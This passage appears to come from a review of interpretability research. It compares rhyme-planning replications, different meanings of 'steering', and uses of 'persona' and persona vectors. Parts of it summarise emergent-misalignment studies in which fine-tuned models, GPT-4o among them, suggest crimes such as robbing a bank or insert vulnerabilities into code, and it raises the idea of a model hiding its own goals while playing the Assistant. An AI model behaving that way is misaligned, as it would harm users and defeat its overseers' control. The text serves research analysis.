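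The second method can miss a plan. Suppose one latent adds (1, 0) at the newline, and later layers turn this into (0, 1) at the end of the line. If the score for "rabbit" depends only on the second number, a search for latents that promote "rabbit" will find one that adds (0, 1) but miss the one that adds (1, 0), which started the process.

"Suppress" also changed its meaning. In Anthropic's experiment, the "rabbit" and "habit" latents were active at the newline, so they could be suppressed. Jacopin's latents were inactive at the final token in all seven combinations. Because there was no activation to remove, setting a latent to −25 only added its vector in reverse, which is a second intervention on the output.

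Jacopin's earlier code also had a bug. It read activations from the wrong place in the network, so three of Gemma's rhyme latents appeared to be active at the final token. All three were exactly zero when read from the correct place.

Jacopin wrote that no software could produce attribution graphs for these transcoders on consumer hardware. This seems too strong for two of the models. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced open cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and support for them in *circuit-tracer*, a program that makes such graphs. The program's PyPI page lists the Gemma and Llama transcoders that Jacopin used. Memory limits may still have been a problem, but someone could probably repeat his tests with latents chosen by attribution.

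### A boundary condition, not a refutation

Jacopin reads his results as "a boundary condition rather than a refutation". He estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is hundreds or thousands of times larger than the models he tested, and planning may appear only in larger models. Small models might also plan in a form that his latents could not reveal, although the patching test makes this less likely for Gemma. The simplest explanation is that the small models improvise. An earlier version of the paper presented improvisation as a finding. Reviewers objected that failing to find a plan does not prove there isn't one, and Jacopin agreed.

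*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used per-layer transcoders and found only part of what Anthropic had reported about rhyme planning. The paper seems at first to contradict Jacopin, who describes it as having reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and mistakenly says it used cross-layer transcoders.

The paper distinguishes two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write text that leads up to that word or concept. For example, when Qwen3 14B completes "Someone who handles financial records is", latents for "accountant" help it choose "an" instead of "a".

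Hanna and Ameisen weakened the latents for one rhyme sound and strengthened those for another at the end of a rhyming couplet's first line. The larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. For comparison, Qwen3 14B rhymed correctly about 60% of the time without any intervention.

The replication tested backward planning by removing the last word from the lines written under the intervention and asking the model, still under the intervention, to supply it. The model produced the new rhyme about as often as when it started from the original line, so the new wording had not made the new rhyme more likely. The graphs suggested that the models began the second line with little planning and, near the end of the line, looked back for the rhyme sound.

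Jacopin therefore measured something different from Hanna and Ameisen. He looked for a planned word and compared every position in the prompt, while they changed a rhyme sound at one position. Both studies tested only two of the same models, Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B, and Hanna and Ameisen also found little sign of planning in those. Whether the larger Qwen3 models "plan their rhymes" depends partly on the definition. They meet the condition for forward planning, but retrieving a sound near the end of a line is closer to what Lindsey and colleagues called improvisation.

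*What's the Plan?* (Maar et al., 2026) uses "planning" even more broadly, describing "implicit planning" as a universal mechanism in models with as few as a billion parameters. Jacopin repeated the paper's method on Llama 3.2 3B and got the same main result, with the share of rhyming lines falling from 60% to 30%. But he notes that the method changes how often a model rhymes without controlling which word it chooses.

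*Where's the Plan?* (2026) provides better evidence about the newline and tested larger models. Probes at the newline could read the upcoming rhyme in all three model families, and more easily in larger models. However, patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. In its early layers, changing the activation at the first line's last word changed the rhyme. From about layer 30, intervening at the newline had this effect instead, producing the chosen rhyme in 85–95% of cases. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, intervening at the newline had almost no effect.

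At least one open model therefore uses the line break much as described in the second claim. The results also make model size a less convincing explanation for Jacopin's failure to find the effect, since Llama-3.1-70B is larger than Gemma-3-27B and doesn't show it. "The newline" also refers to slightly different things in these models, because Gemma treats a comma and the line break after it as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them into one.

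### List the claims before calling it a replication

These studies are easier to compare claim by claim:

| Claim | Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Jacopin, models up to 2.6B | Hanna and Ameisen, Qwen3 up to 14B | *Where's the Plan?*, Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intervention works at one position | Yes | Yes | Not tested | No, the position depends on the layer |
| That position is the line break | Yes | No | Not compared with other positions | Yes, in later layers |
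| The model represents the planned word there | Yes, in about half of the poems | Not found | A rhyme sound, not a word | A rhyme, not a particular word |

Jacopin's study supported the first claim but not the second, while a study of Gemma-3-27B supported the second but not the first. Describing both simply as replications of rhyme planning would lead readers to conclude wrongly that they agreed.

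Researchers can prevent this by listing the component claims, and the result that would support each one, before they call a study a replication. Just rerunning the original code would not be enough. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer for interpretability research that separately checks whether a study's conclusions match its evidence, whether its results are reproducible and whether they generalise. Jacopin's spike at the final token could be reproducible and still leave open which part of Anthropic's result it supported. With a list of claims, he could have reported in April that the first held in his models and the second did not, because the same chart already showed no effect at the line break.

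## "Steering": prompts, activations and weights under one word

In the experiments on rhyme, researchers steered Claude 3.5 Haiku by adding a "green" latent to its activations. Other researchers use "steer" to mean giving a model an instruction in its prompt or retraining its weights. A paper reporting that steering works may not contradict one reporting that it fails, because the two may have tested different methods.

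### Four ways to change a model's behaviour

Suppose we want a language model to mention baseball whatever question it answers. The simplest way is to put an instruction *p* before the question *x*:

M(*x*) → M(*p*, *x*)

The model's activations change too, but only because it is reading a different text.

Another way is to add a vector to the activations at one layer while the model runs:

*h* → *h* + *αv*

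Here *h* is the activation, *v* is a vector associated with baseball and *α* sets the strength. Researchers often compute *v* as the difference between the mean activations on texts about baseball and on other texts, as in the section on directions. They also have to decide where in the text to add *v*. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) adds it only at the last token, while many other papers add it at every token.

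With a sparse autoencoder, a researcher can instead clamp a latent, which means setting its activity to a fixed value *c*. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this in three steps. They record the SAE's reconstruction error, replace the latent's activity *f* with *c*, and add the error back to the new reconstruction. Everything except the chosen latent cancels out, which leaves

*h* → *h* + (*c* − *f*)*d*

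where *d* is the latent's dictionary vector. Clamping is therefore a form of addition in which the amount depends on the text. If *c* is 10, it adds 10*d* where the latent is inactive, adds 2*d* where its activity is 8, and subtracts 2*d* where its activity is 12.

Finally, an engineer can change the weights:

*W* → *W* + Δ*W*

This is fine-tuning. A cheaper version called LoRA builds Δ*W* by multiplying two small matrices, so there are far fewer numbers to train.

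| Operation | What it changes | How long it lasts | What success shows about the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an instruction | The text | While the instruction is in the text | Very little, except that the model can act on the instruction |
| Adding a vector | Activations at chosen layers and tokens | While someone intervenes | Later layers turn this change into the behaviour |
| Clamping a latent | The part of the activation that the latent contributes | While someone intervenes | Later layers turn this latent's vector, at this level, into the behaviour |
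| Changing weights | The model itself | Until someone restores the old weights | The new weights produce the behaviour, which may reveal little about the old ones |

Changing activations can have the same effect as changing weights. For example, adding the same *αv* at every token is equivalent to storing *αv* in the model as a constant that the layer always adds. The two methods differ here in how easily someone can undo them.

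### Is prompting a kind of steering?

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) distinguish fine-tuning, which modifies weights, from prompting, which modifies the input, and steering, which modifies activations. They use "adaptation" for all three.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses "steering" less consistently. It compares ways of making a model include a concept in its answers. One appendix defines steering as intervening on activations, and the paper calls prompting and fine-tuning "non-steering baselines". But the abstract reports that prompting is the best method "for steering", and another appendix describes "prompt-based steering".

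According to the same appendix on history, researchers were already changing generated images by adding vectors to a network's activations in 2016. Subramani and colleagues proposed "steering vectors" for text in 2022 as an alternative to fine-tuning and to searching for better prompts. "Steering" now often includes those methods too, which helps explain the confusion.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) explicitly counts prompting as steering and concludes that "prompt-based steering" outperforms "activation-based steering" overall. Ostermann and colleagues would have to describe the same result as prompting outperforming steering. Both descriptions fit the same measurements, although they sound opposed.

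The meaning of "steerability" varies even more. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) defines it as how effectively engineering interventions can change a system's behaviour. These interventions include training, although the experiments only add short instructions to prompts. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for whether adding a vector to the activations succeeds. A model that follows instructions well but responds badly to added vectors would be highly steerable in the first sense and barely steerable in the second.

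Tan and colleagues use "steerability" for a measure of how a particular vector performs on a particular dataset. They found that datasets that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in another, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Hoscilowicz uses the word for a property of an AI system, so the same conclusion would be strange in that sense.

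Papers also differ on what "steering vector" means. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, May 2026) uses it for the whole intervention, and calls *v* the "steering direction" and *α* the "steering factor". Tan and colleagues call *v* itself the steering vector. Other papers call *α* the "multiplier", "coefficient" or "strength".

Bao and colleagues separated the two parts, *α* and *v*, because they wanted to train both. In one dimension, *α* = 1 with *v* = 2 gives the same intervention as *α* = 2 with *v* = 1. But if a training step changes *v* by 0.1, the product *αv* changes by 0.1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. They worked out that if one part learns faster, the other has to learn proportionally more slowly to keep training stable.

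### Three studies that seem to disagree

AxBench is often cited as evidence that activation steering works badly. It tested 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models, using ordinary instructions unrelated to the concept. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any of them is zero. On average, prompting scored 0.894 and LoRA scored 0.615. Adding a difference of means scored 0.239, adding an SAE latent's vector scored 0.165, and clamping the latent scored 0.088.

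Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. In each question, one answer shows the target behaviour and the other doesn't. They subtracted the model's score for the second answer from its score for the first at seven vector strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a line through the results. The slope of this line is their measure of steerability. For several datasets, almost half of the individual questions had a negative slope, which means the vector pushed the model away from the target behaviour.

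*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, November 2025) reported a more favourable result. It tested 50 behaviours, from using capital letters to impersonating Marie Curie, on Llama 3.1 8B. For personality traits, adding a vector scored 90.8 out of 100 for how strongly the answers showed the trait, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same model. For public figures, adding a vector scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1.

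| | Wu and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Several ways of choosing a vector, added at one layer | Difference of means, added at the last token | Difference of means, added at layer 15 |
| Compared with | Prompting and fine-tuning | The same model at other strengths | Prompting |
| Measure of success | Concept, instruction and fluency combined | Change in preference between two answers | Strength of the trait, with relevance and coherence separate |
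| Main result | Far behind prompting | Works on average for many datasets, but reverses for many questions | Close to prompting for some traits, far behind for others |

The contradiction between the first and third studies mostly disappears when we use the same measure. Bas and Novak found that answers with an added vector scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompting scored at least 78.6 and about 88. If we combine these averages with the trait scores as AxBench does, adding a vector gets about 56 out of 100 for personality and prompting gets about 85. This calculation is rough because the relevance and coherence figures cover all 50 behaviours, but it suggests that "steering matches prompting" was true only of the trait scores, and that prompting would have won under AxBench's scoring.

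A vector can also work on average and still fail often. Suppose the preference for the desired answer rises by 1 per unit of strength on 60% of questions and falls by 0.5 on the other 40%. The average slope is 0.4, which would look like a success in a paper that reports only averages. Even a positive slope doesn't guarantee a different answer. If the preference rises from −5 to −2, the vector has worked by Tan and colleagues' measure, but the model still chooses the other option.

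The reversals are a factual problem that better wording can't fix. Some of them depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, or whether it was "Yes" or "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels when computing the vectors. The preferred label varied between datasets, and much of the variation had no known cause. Tan and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, so the share of reversals could be quite different in free text.

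### How the results have changed

AxBench's assessment of SAEs now looks too pessimistic. It took its concepts from automatic descriptions of the latents, and Wu and colleagues acknowledged that bad descriptions partly caused the low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange. They looked for latents active in posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", but not in others. They kept the best matches and chose a separate strength for each.

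On several of the sites, the clamped latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen used the original descriptions for 100 random latents, they got results similar to AxBench's. The two papers' findings are therefore consistent if "SAEs" in AxBench's title means latents with those descriptions.

However, the comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds. LoRA was scored on AxBench's own concepts, and many of the Stack Exchange tags were simpler. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags, so LoRA might have too. The gap between clamping and prompting is better evidence. It nearly closed on the grade for including the concept, which suggests that the new labels described the latents' effects much more accurately.

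Bao and colleagues changed the picture for trained vectors. Their method adds a vector to only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, or the first four and last four, instead of the whole text. They tested it on AxBench and also measured how the intervention affected the model's answers to school maths problems:

| Model | AxBench score, prompting | AxBench score, trained vector | Maths accuracy, no intervention | Maths accuracy, prompting | Maths accuracy, trained vector |
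|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.698 | 0.803 | 79.0% | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.075 | 0.905 | 93.0% | 88.6% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.060 | 1.102 | 97.0% | 93.4% | 79.2% |

AxBench's finding that prompting beats every other method no longer holds for two of these three models. But the trained vector reduced maths accuracy more than prompting did in all three. Adding a trained vector to the whole text reduced it far more, to below 7% in every model. Two people could reasonably disagree about which method "works better" on Qwen2.5 because one cares only about the concept and the other also needs correct sums.

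Several studies agree that adding a vector is a poor way to control exact wording or formatting. Xu and colleagues tested targets at three levels of detail, such as expressing enthusiasm, using celebratory language and including the word "hooray". On Gemma 2 9B, a difference-of-means vector averaged 3.00 out of 4 on the broadest targets, and a prompt without examples averaged 2.96. On the most specific targets, the vector averaged 0.09 and the prompt 3.12. A vector trained on examples averaged 1.92 on these targets, still well below the prompt. Fan and colleagues also had their lowest success rates with surface properties such as emojis and capital letters, although they used different models and a different measure. This may be because adding the same vector at every token suits a topic or tone better than a word that should appear once.

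Other disagreements are harder to resolve. On Gemma 2 2B, AxBench found that the weights of a linear probe made a much worse vector than the difference of means, while Fan and colleagues found the two about equally good, with success rates of 23% and 22%. AxBench picked the best strength for each concept, whereas Fan and colleagues averaged over all the strengths they tried, 45 for the difference of means and 18 for the probe. A vector that succeeds at 3 out of 10 strengths has a success rate of 30%, but adding ten strengths that are far too high would cut that to 15%, even though the vector hasn't changed. The studies also used different concepts, so a new comparison would be needed to tell whether their results conflict.

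The percentages in Fan and colleagues' study are low partly for the same reason. Averaged over steering strengths, between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method. This average is useful to anyone who has to guess a strength in advance, but it does not measure how often someone would succeed if they could test several strengths and keep the best.

### Does the model use the vector?

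Researchers often find that changing a vector changes a model's behaviour, then conclude that the model uses that vector to produce the behaviour. Bas and Novak, for example, infer from their results that personality traits "appear to be densely represented in the activation space". Jørgensen and Hansen write that successful steering would confirm the "ground truth" label of a latent.

The toy network from the first section shows why this doesn't follow. Its score for recommending a film is 2*a*₁ + *a*₂, and it ignores *a*₃. Adding any of these vectors raises the score by exactly 2:

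- (1, 0, 0)
- (0, 2, 0)
- (1, 0, 50)

We can't tell them apart by the score alone, although the third consists almost entirely of something that doesn't affect the network's output. The second could work even if *a*₂ were zero for every real review, as in the dispute about "illusions". Each case shows how later layers respond to a change, but not whether the network makes that change itself when it processes an admiring review.

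Bao and colleagues found something similar in real models. The best vector for the whole text and the best vector for a few prompt tokens point in different directions, even when both are trained to produce the same behaviour. The model may use both, at different tokens. But because both were trained to produce the behaviour, we would expect them to succeed whether or not the model normally uses either.

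A failed attempt at steering is just as hard to interpret. AxBench found that probes detected concepts very well, scoring 0.940 where guessing scores 0.5, but using their weights as steering vectors gave an overall score of only 0.098. SAE latents were much worse at detection (0.695) but better at changing behaviour (0.165). As explained in the section on directions, the vector that detects a concept need not be the one that changes it, so when a probe's vector fails to steer, that doesn't show that the concept is missing or that the model doesn't use it.

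Steering can also fail because the strength is wrong. Vectors trained with the strength *α* fixed at 1 scored 0.072 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.024 on Gemma 2 9B. Training them with varying strengths, and then choosing the best strength for each concept, raised the scores to 0.663 and 0.788. The models and the training goal were the same, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the low scores that these concepts had no usable direction.

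This is also a problem for Bas and Novak's explanation of their results. They suggest that adding a vector can adjust a disposition, such as neuroticism, but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. That is plausible, but they intervened at only one layer and acknowledge that other behaviours might need other layers. In a separate experiment that varied the vector's strength, they report that character types such as pirates reached higher peak scores than personality traits, which is hard to reconcile with a simple division between dispositions and knowledge.

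When steering a latent works less well than prompting, that is also weak evidence about the model's internals. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers train these models to follow instructions, which makes prompting a very strong baseline. It is the right baseline for choosing a method to deploy, but a researcher testing whether a latent has any causal effect should compare it with no intervention and with random vectors of the same length.

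To show that a model uses a vector, researchers need evidence from ordinary inputs. The activation should have a larger component along the vector when the behaviour occurs, and removing that component should weaken the behaviour. If researchers add the vector, they should keep its strength within the range the model normally produces. None of these tests is conclusive alone. For example, removing a component can also damage unrelated computations.

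Jørgensen and Hansen's method goes further than steering alone because it starts with latents that are active in posts on the right subject. If a latent is active in posts about baseball and also makes the model write about baseball, "baseball" is probably a good label for it. But they chose each latent's strength by how well the resulting answers scored, not by how active the latent normally is. To show that the model relies on the latent, someone would have to set it to zero while the model processes text about baseball and check whether the model gets worse at continuing that text.

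## "Persona": role, character, trait or vector

In their steering experiments, Bas and Novak adjusted personality traits such as neuroticism and also made a model impersonate Marie Curie. Researchers use "persona" for both, though neuroticism is a single trait and Marie Curie is a person with many. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, write that the word has no precise definition for language models, and that recent papers use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which shares two authors with that paper, also write that its meaning "stays vague".

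### Invented customers, assigned roles and simulated characters

In design research, a persona is an invented person who stands for a group of real users, such as a company's typical customer. Salminen, Amin and Jansen (2025), in *Using AI for User Representation*, analysed 83 "persona prompts" from 27 articles. They use the term for instructions for a language model to write or evaluate such a persona.

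In prompting guides, people instead assign a persona to the model. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) gives the example "Take on the role of a clinician". The same prompt produced three different sets of attributes in three conversations, so assigning a role does not determine the character. Some design researchers combine the two senses by telling the model to answer as the invented user.

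Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use "persona" for any character that a language model can simulate. In one of their examples, a model continues a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To do this well, it has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. On their account, models learn to simulate many such characters while learning to predict text in pretraining, and later training refines one of them, "the Assistant". Marks and colleagues distinguish this character from the "AI assistant", the whole system that people use.

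Their theory predicts the effects of training from the sort of character who would give the trained answer. Someone who secretly inserts vulnerabilities into code is probably malicious, so training a model to do this should make the Assistant more malicious in general. This happens in practice, and researchers call it emergent misalignment. If the prompts in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, the same answers are evidence only that the character follows instructions, and the broad misbehaviour doesn't appear.

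Minder and colleagues define a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. By this definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona, as long as their values stay the same.

### How to extract a persona vector

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the procedure, which they adapted for their own study:

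1. Describe the persona, such as "evil", and write a rubric for scoring it.
2. Write contrasting prompts, some that elicit the persona and some that suppress it.
3. Have the model respond to each kind of prompt.
4. Have another model score each response from 0 to 100 for the persona and for coherence, and discard those that fail on either.
5. Average the activations at one layer over the tokens of the remaining responses.
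6. Subtract the average for the suppressing prompts from the average for the eliciting prompts.

The persona vector is a difference of means, *v* = *h*⁺ − *h*⁻. Suppose a layer has three numbers that track malice, formality and humour. If the evil responses average *h*⁺ = (5, 2, 1) and the harmless ones average *h*⁻ = (1, 2, 1), then *v* = (4, 0, 0). A villainous pirate at (5, −3, 4) and a corrupt judge at (5, 4, 0) have the same component along this vector, because it measures only how malicious they are.

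Real vectors are unlikely to isolate a trait this neatly. If the evil responses were also funnier and averaged (5, 2, 3), the vector would be (4, 0, 2), and adding it would make the model more malicious and funnier.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) lists "evil", "sycophancy", "hallucination", "humorous", "passionate" and "loser" as personas. Hallucination is a tendency to make things up, but the entry for "loser" describes a kind of person. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts a persona vector for each of the Big Five personality traits used in psychology.

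Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, applied the procedure to styles of reasoning. One pair of opposing prompts is "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline". The resulting vector measures the difference between planning and not planning, even though the first prompt sounds like a description of a person. They extracted eight such vectors, one for each stage of solving a problem, and tracked them while four models answered multiple-choice questions.

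These measurements helped predict whether an answer would be correct, but not clearly better than measurements along random vectors, so their predictive value can't be attributed to the reasoning styles. Adding or subtracting the vectors at selected paragraphs improved accuracy in three models but reduced it from 53.0% to 38.5% in the fourth. Herrmann and colleagues say that "polylogue", their name for the changing measurements, does not imply separate agents or voices inside the model.

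Lu, Gallagher and colleagues came closer to vectors for whole characters in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They had three models play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. To get a vector for each role, they averaged the model's activations over the responses in which it played the role convincingly enough. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variation among these vectors. The main dimension had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other, near the model's default behaviour.

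When Lu and colleagues repeated this with 240 traits, the main dimension again separated traits typical of an assistant, such as "calm", from others such as "flippant". They call both sets of vectors "persona vectors", but they also use the narrower terms "role vector" and "trait vector", which make clear which kind they measured.

### A latent called "toxic persona"

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses "persona" for some of the latents in a sparse autoencoder. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user then asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank.

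The researchers compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning to find what had changed. Out of 2.1 million latents, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most and tried steering with each. They kept the ten that controlled misbehaviour most strongly. Adding these latents' vectors made the original model misbehave, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better.

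The strongest was latent 10. It was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a persona. Adding its vector produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent and interpreted it as "a simulated character with consistent traits". That interpretation is plausible, but a latent for malice as a trait could be active on many of the same texts.

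They called three other latents "sarcastic persona" latents. The ten also include latents for understatement, scathing reviews and first-person narrative, which sound more like writing styles than characters.

Different latents also caused different kinds of misbehaviour. Latent 10 led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a latent for satire could cause factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single latent. We would expect a match if fine-tuning switched on one character and one latent represented that character. The results fit a mixture of traits better. However, the evidence that latent 10 affects misbehaviour doesn't depend on its name.

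In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents in four open models. They searched a million web documents for the latents' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This strengthens the link between the latents and characters, but such stories are also an obvious place for a model to learn about malice.

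### Persona vectors during pretraining

To find out when persona vectors first appear, Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied 17 checkpoints (versions saved at different points in pretraining) of OLMo-3 7B, using the personas "evil", "sycophantic", "impolite" and "humorous". Models at this stage do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a man called Alex, who intended to cause harm, and had the model continue a text about what he would do with his neighbour's lost wallet.

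Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although the one for humour barely worked even at the end. Vectors from early checkpoints could also steer the finished model. Results were broadly similar for a second model, Apertus-8B, but its earliest available checkpoint was 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Most of its "evil" vectors also had almost no effect on the finished model.

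The vectors also changed during pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final versions, which is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions but still means they pointed in quite different directions. The evil responses used to compute the vectors changed too, and sadism became more common in them early on. Two "evil" vectors from different checkpoints may therefore measure somewhat different mixtures of behaviour.

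These findings support the trait sense of "persona". Alex is a character, but the procedure compares responses that show a trait with responses that show its opposite. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis "stays at the trait level" and suggest testing whole characters next. They still take their results to support the persona selection model's proposal that later training elicits existing personas. That model requires traits to be available early, but so would a theory in which later training combines existing traits into a new character.

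### When traits serve as evidence for characters

Marks and colleagues similarly infer that fine-tuning changes the Assistant through characters learned in pretraining, citing Chen and colleagues' trait vectors and latent 10 as evidence. Such evidence is relevant because, if the Assistant is a simulated character, the model should represent the Assistant's sarcasm much as it represents sarcasm in a novel.

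But we can't tell from traits alone how much of a model's behaviour comes from a character. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model is a neutral simulation engine and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation. At the other, the model has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. An actor with hidden goals could use the same representation of sarcasm as any other character, so we can't determine which view is right by finding that representation.

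Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is. They also warn that representations inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may find them more often and overestimate the support for the theory. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that the theory doesn't predict how coherent a persona produced by fine-tuning will be, or whether that persona will fully explain the model's behaviour.

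*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that the model's character changes. Its behavioural evidence is that training on answers written in a particular character caused stronger and more general misbehaviour than training on answers that were merely wrong. Its evidence about the model's internals comes from measurements along persona vectors. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) objects that these measurements are only correlational. That objection is about causation and would apply even if everyone agreed on what "persona" meant.

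Minder and colleagues tested the character sense more directly. They added short first-person comments to about 10% of the pretraining documents. The comments all expressed the values of one invented speaker, based on a written constitution. Later training linked the AI assistant to this speaker.

The comments had more effect when the researchers included them from the start of pretraining than when they added them only near the end. In moral dilemmas not covered in training, models with the early comments chose the risky option less often. This advantage grew from about 4 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter model, which also trained on five times as much text. The benefits shrank when the later training did not match the speaker. This is better evidence for a simulated character than a trait vector would be, although the models may have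 learned a collection of values without representing a single speaker.

### From persona vectors to individual minds

In *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), two philosophers ask which entity would have the beliefs and desires if language models have something like them. The answer isn't obvious, because one model can hold many conversations at once on computers in different cities. Beckmann and Butlin first defend the "virtual instance", meaning the model as it takes part in one conversation. They then use research on personas to propose two alternatives:

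- Instance-persona view: a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. If the persona changes, a different mind takes over.
- Model-persona view: a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce one persona, in any number of conversations.

They illustrate the difference with "Aura", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for a seemingly conscious entity that some users believe they have discovered in a chatbot. Suppose a user loses their account, starts again with the same model and gradually brings back Aura's behaviour. The user has found the same mind according to the model-persona view, but a new mind with a similar character according to the instance-persona view.

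Both alternatives draw on three hypotheses, and the evidence for each uses "persona" differently:

| Hypothesis | Main evidence | Sense of "persona" |
|---|---|---|
| Single directions change behaviour in most contexts | Persona vectors and emergent misalignment | Trait |
| These directions form a space with few dimensions | Lu and colleagues' 275 roles | Role |
| The space has separate, stable regions | The Assistant, an "evil" persona and Aura | Character |

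The argument therefore requires both the trait sense and the character sense. Traits are the coordinates, and a character is a region that the model tends to enter and stay in. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that the model-persona view depends on the third hypothesis, because without it there is no clear way to say that two conversations contain the same persona. The instance-persona view might work with another way of deciding when a persona has changed.

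The evidence for separate regions is still limited. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice change in similar directions, and a model that has become "evil" during a conversation is hard to change back. But we would also expect the first result if malice varied along a single scale with no boundaries. In the conversation that led to Aura, the activations moved steadily away from the Assistant, which fits a continuous space at least as well as separate regions.

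A better test would be to move the activations from the Assistant towards Aura in equal steps. If the behaviour hardly changed at first and then switched suddenly, that would support separate regions, as a similar experiment by Gupta and colleagues did for days of the week.

The second hypothesis has a different problem. Beckmann and Butlin argue that a model can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona, because the role is too shallow. Most of the 275 roles may be equally shallow, so a map of them might not show how the deeper personas are arranged. Lu and colleagues found a similar result for traits, but this helps only a little because they also obtained those vectors by prompting.

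Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the model had drifted towards Aura. They shifted the stored activations from its earlier replies towards the Assistant and asked "who are you?" ten times. With the edit, the model called itself a language model every time, while without it, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine". This suggests that a persona persists partly because the model draws on its own earlier activations. The result is preliminary evidence of continuity within a conversation, but the model-persona view requires a connection between separate conversations, which this mechanism can't provide.

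One objection is that a persona is a personality, not a mind. Phineas Gage's personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain, but we normally regard him as the same person before and after. Two people can also have similar personalities without being one person. Beckmann and Butlin find this position coherent but don't think we have to accept it, since personas have the consistent values and traits that we expect of a mind. The disagreement is about what makes something the same mind, so better measurements of persona vectors won't settle it. Beckmann and Butlin aim only to show that all three views deserve serious consideration.

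### The case for keeping a broad word

Several papers use evidence about traits to support claims about characters. This is not known to have produced a false result, and the documented problem so far is confusion. For example, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports that prompting and ordinary fine-tuning "reliably elicit personas" but hardly change how a model represents truth, while emergent misalignment changes it more. Beckmann and Butlin cite the same study as evidence that historical figures such as Darwin are roles and not personas.

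Attempts to separate the senses have also produced conflicting terms. *On the functional self of LLMs* distinguishes a lasting "functional self" from both the trained assistant character and the shallow personas that a prompt can produce. The following works disagree about whether "persona" refers to something deep or shallow:

| Work | Deeper or more lasting | Shallower or more visible |
|---|---|---|
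| *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* | Character | Persona |
| *On the functional self of LLMs* | Functional self, or deep character | Persona |
| Beckmann and Butlin | Persona | Role |

Marks and colleagues, by contrast, use "persona" and "character" for the same thing. Any narrow definition of "persona" would now conflict with how at least some of these works use the word.

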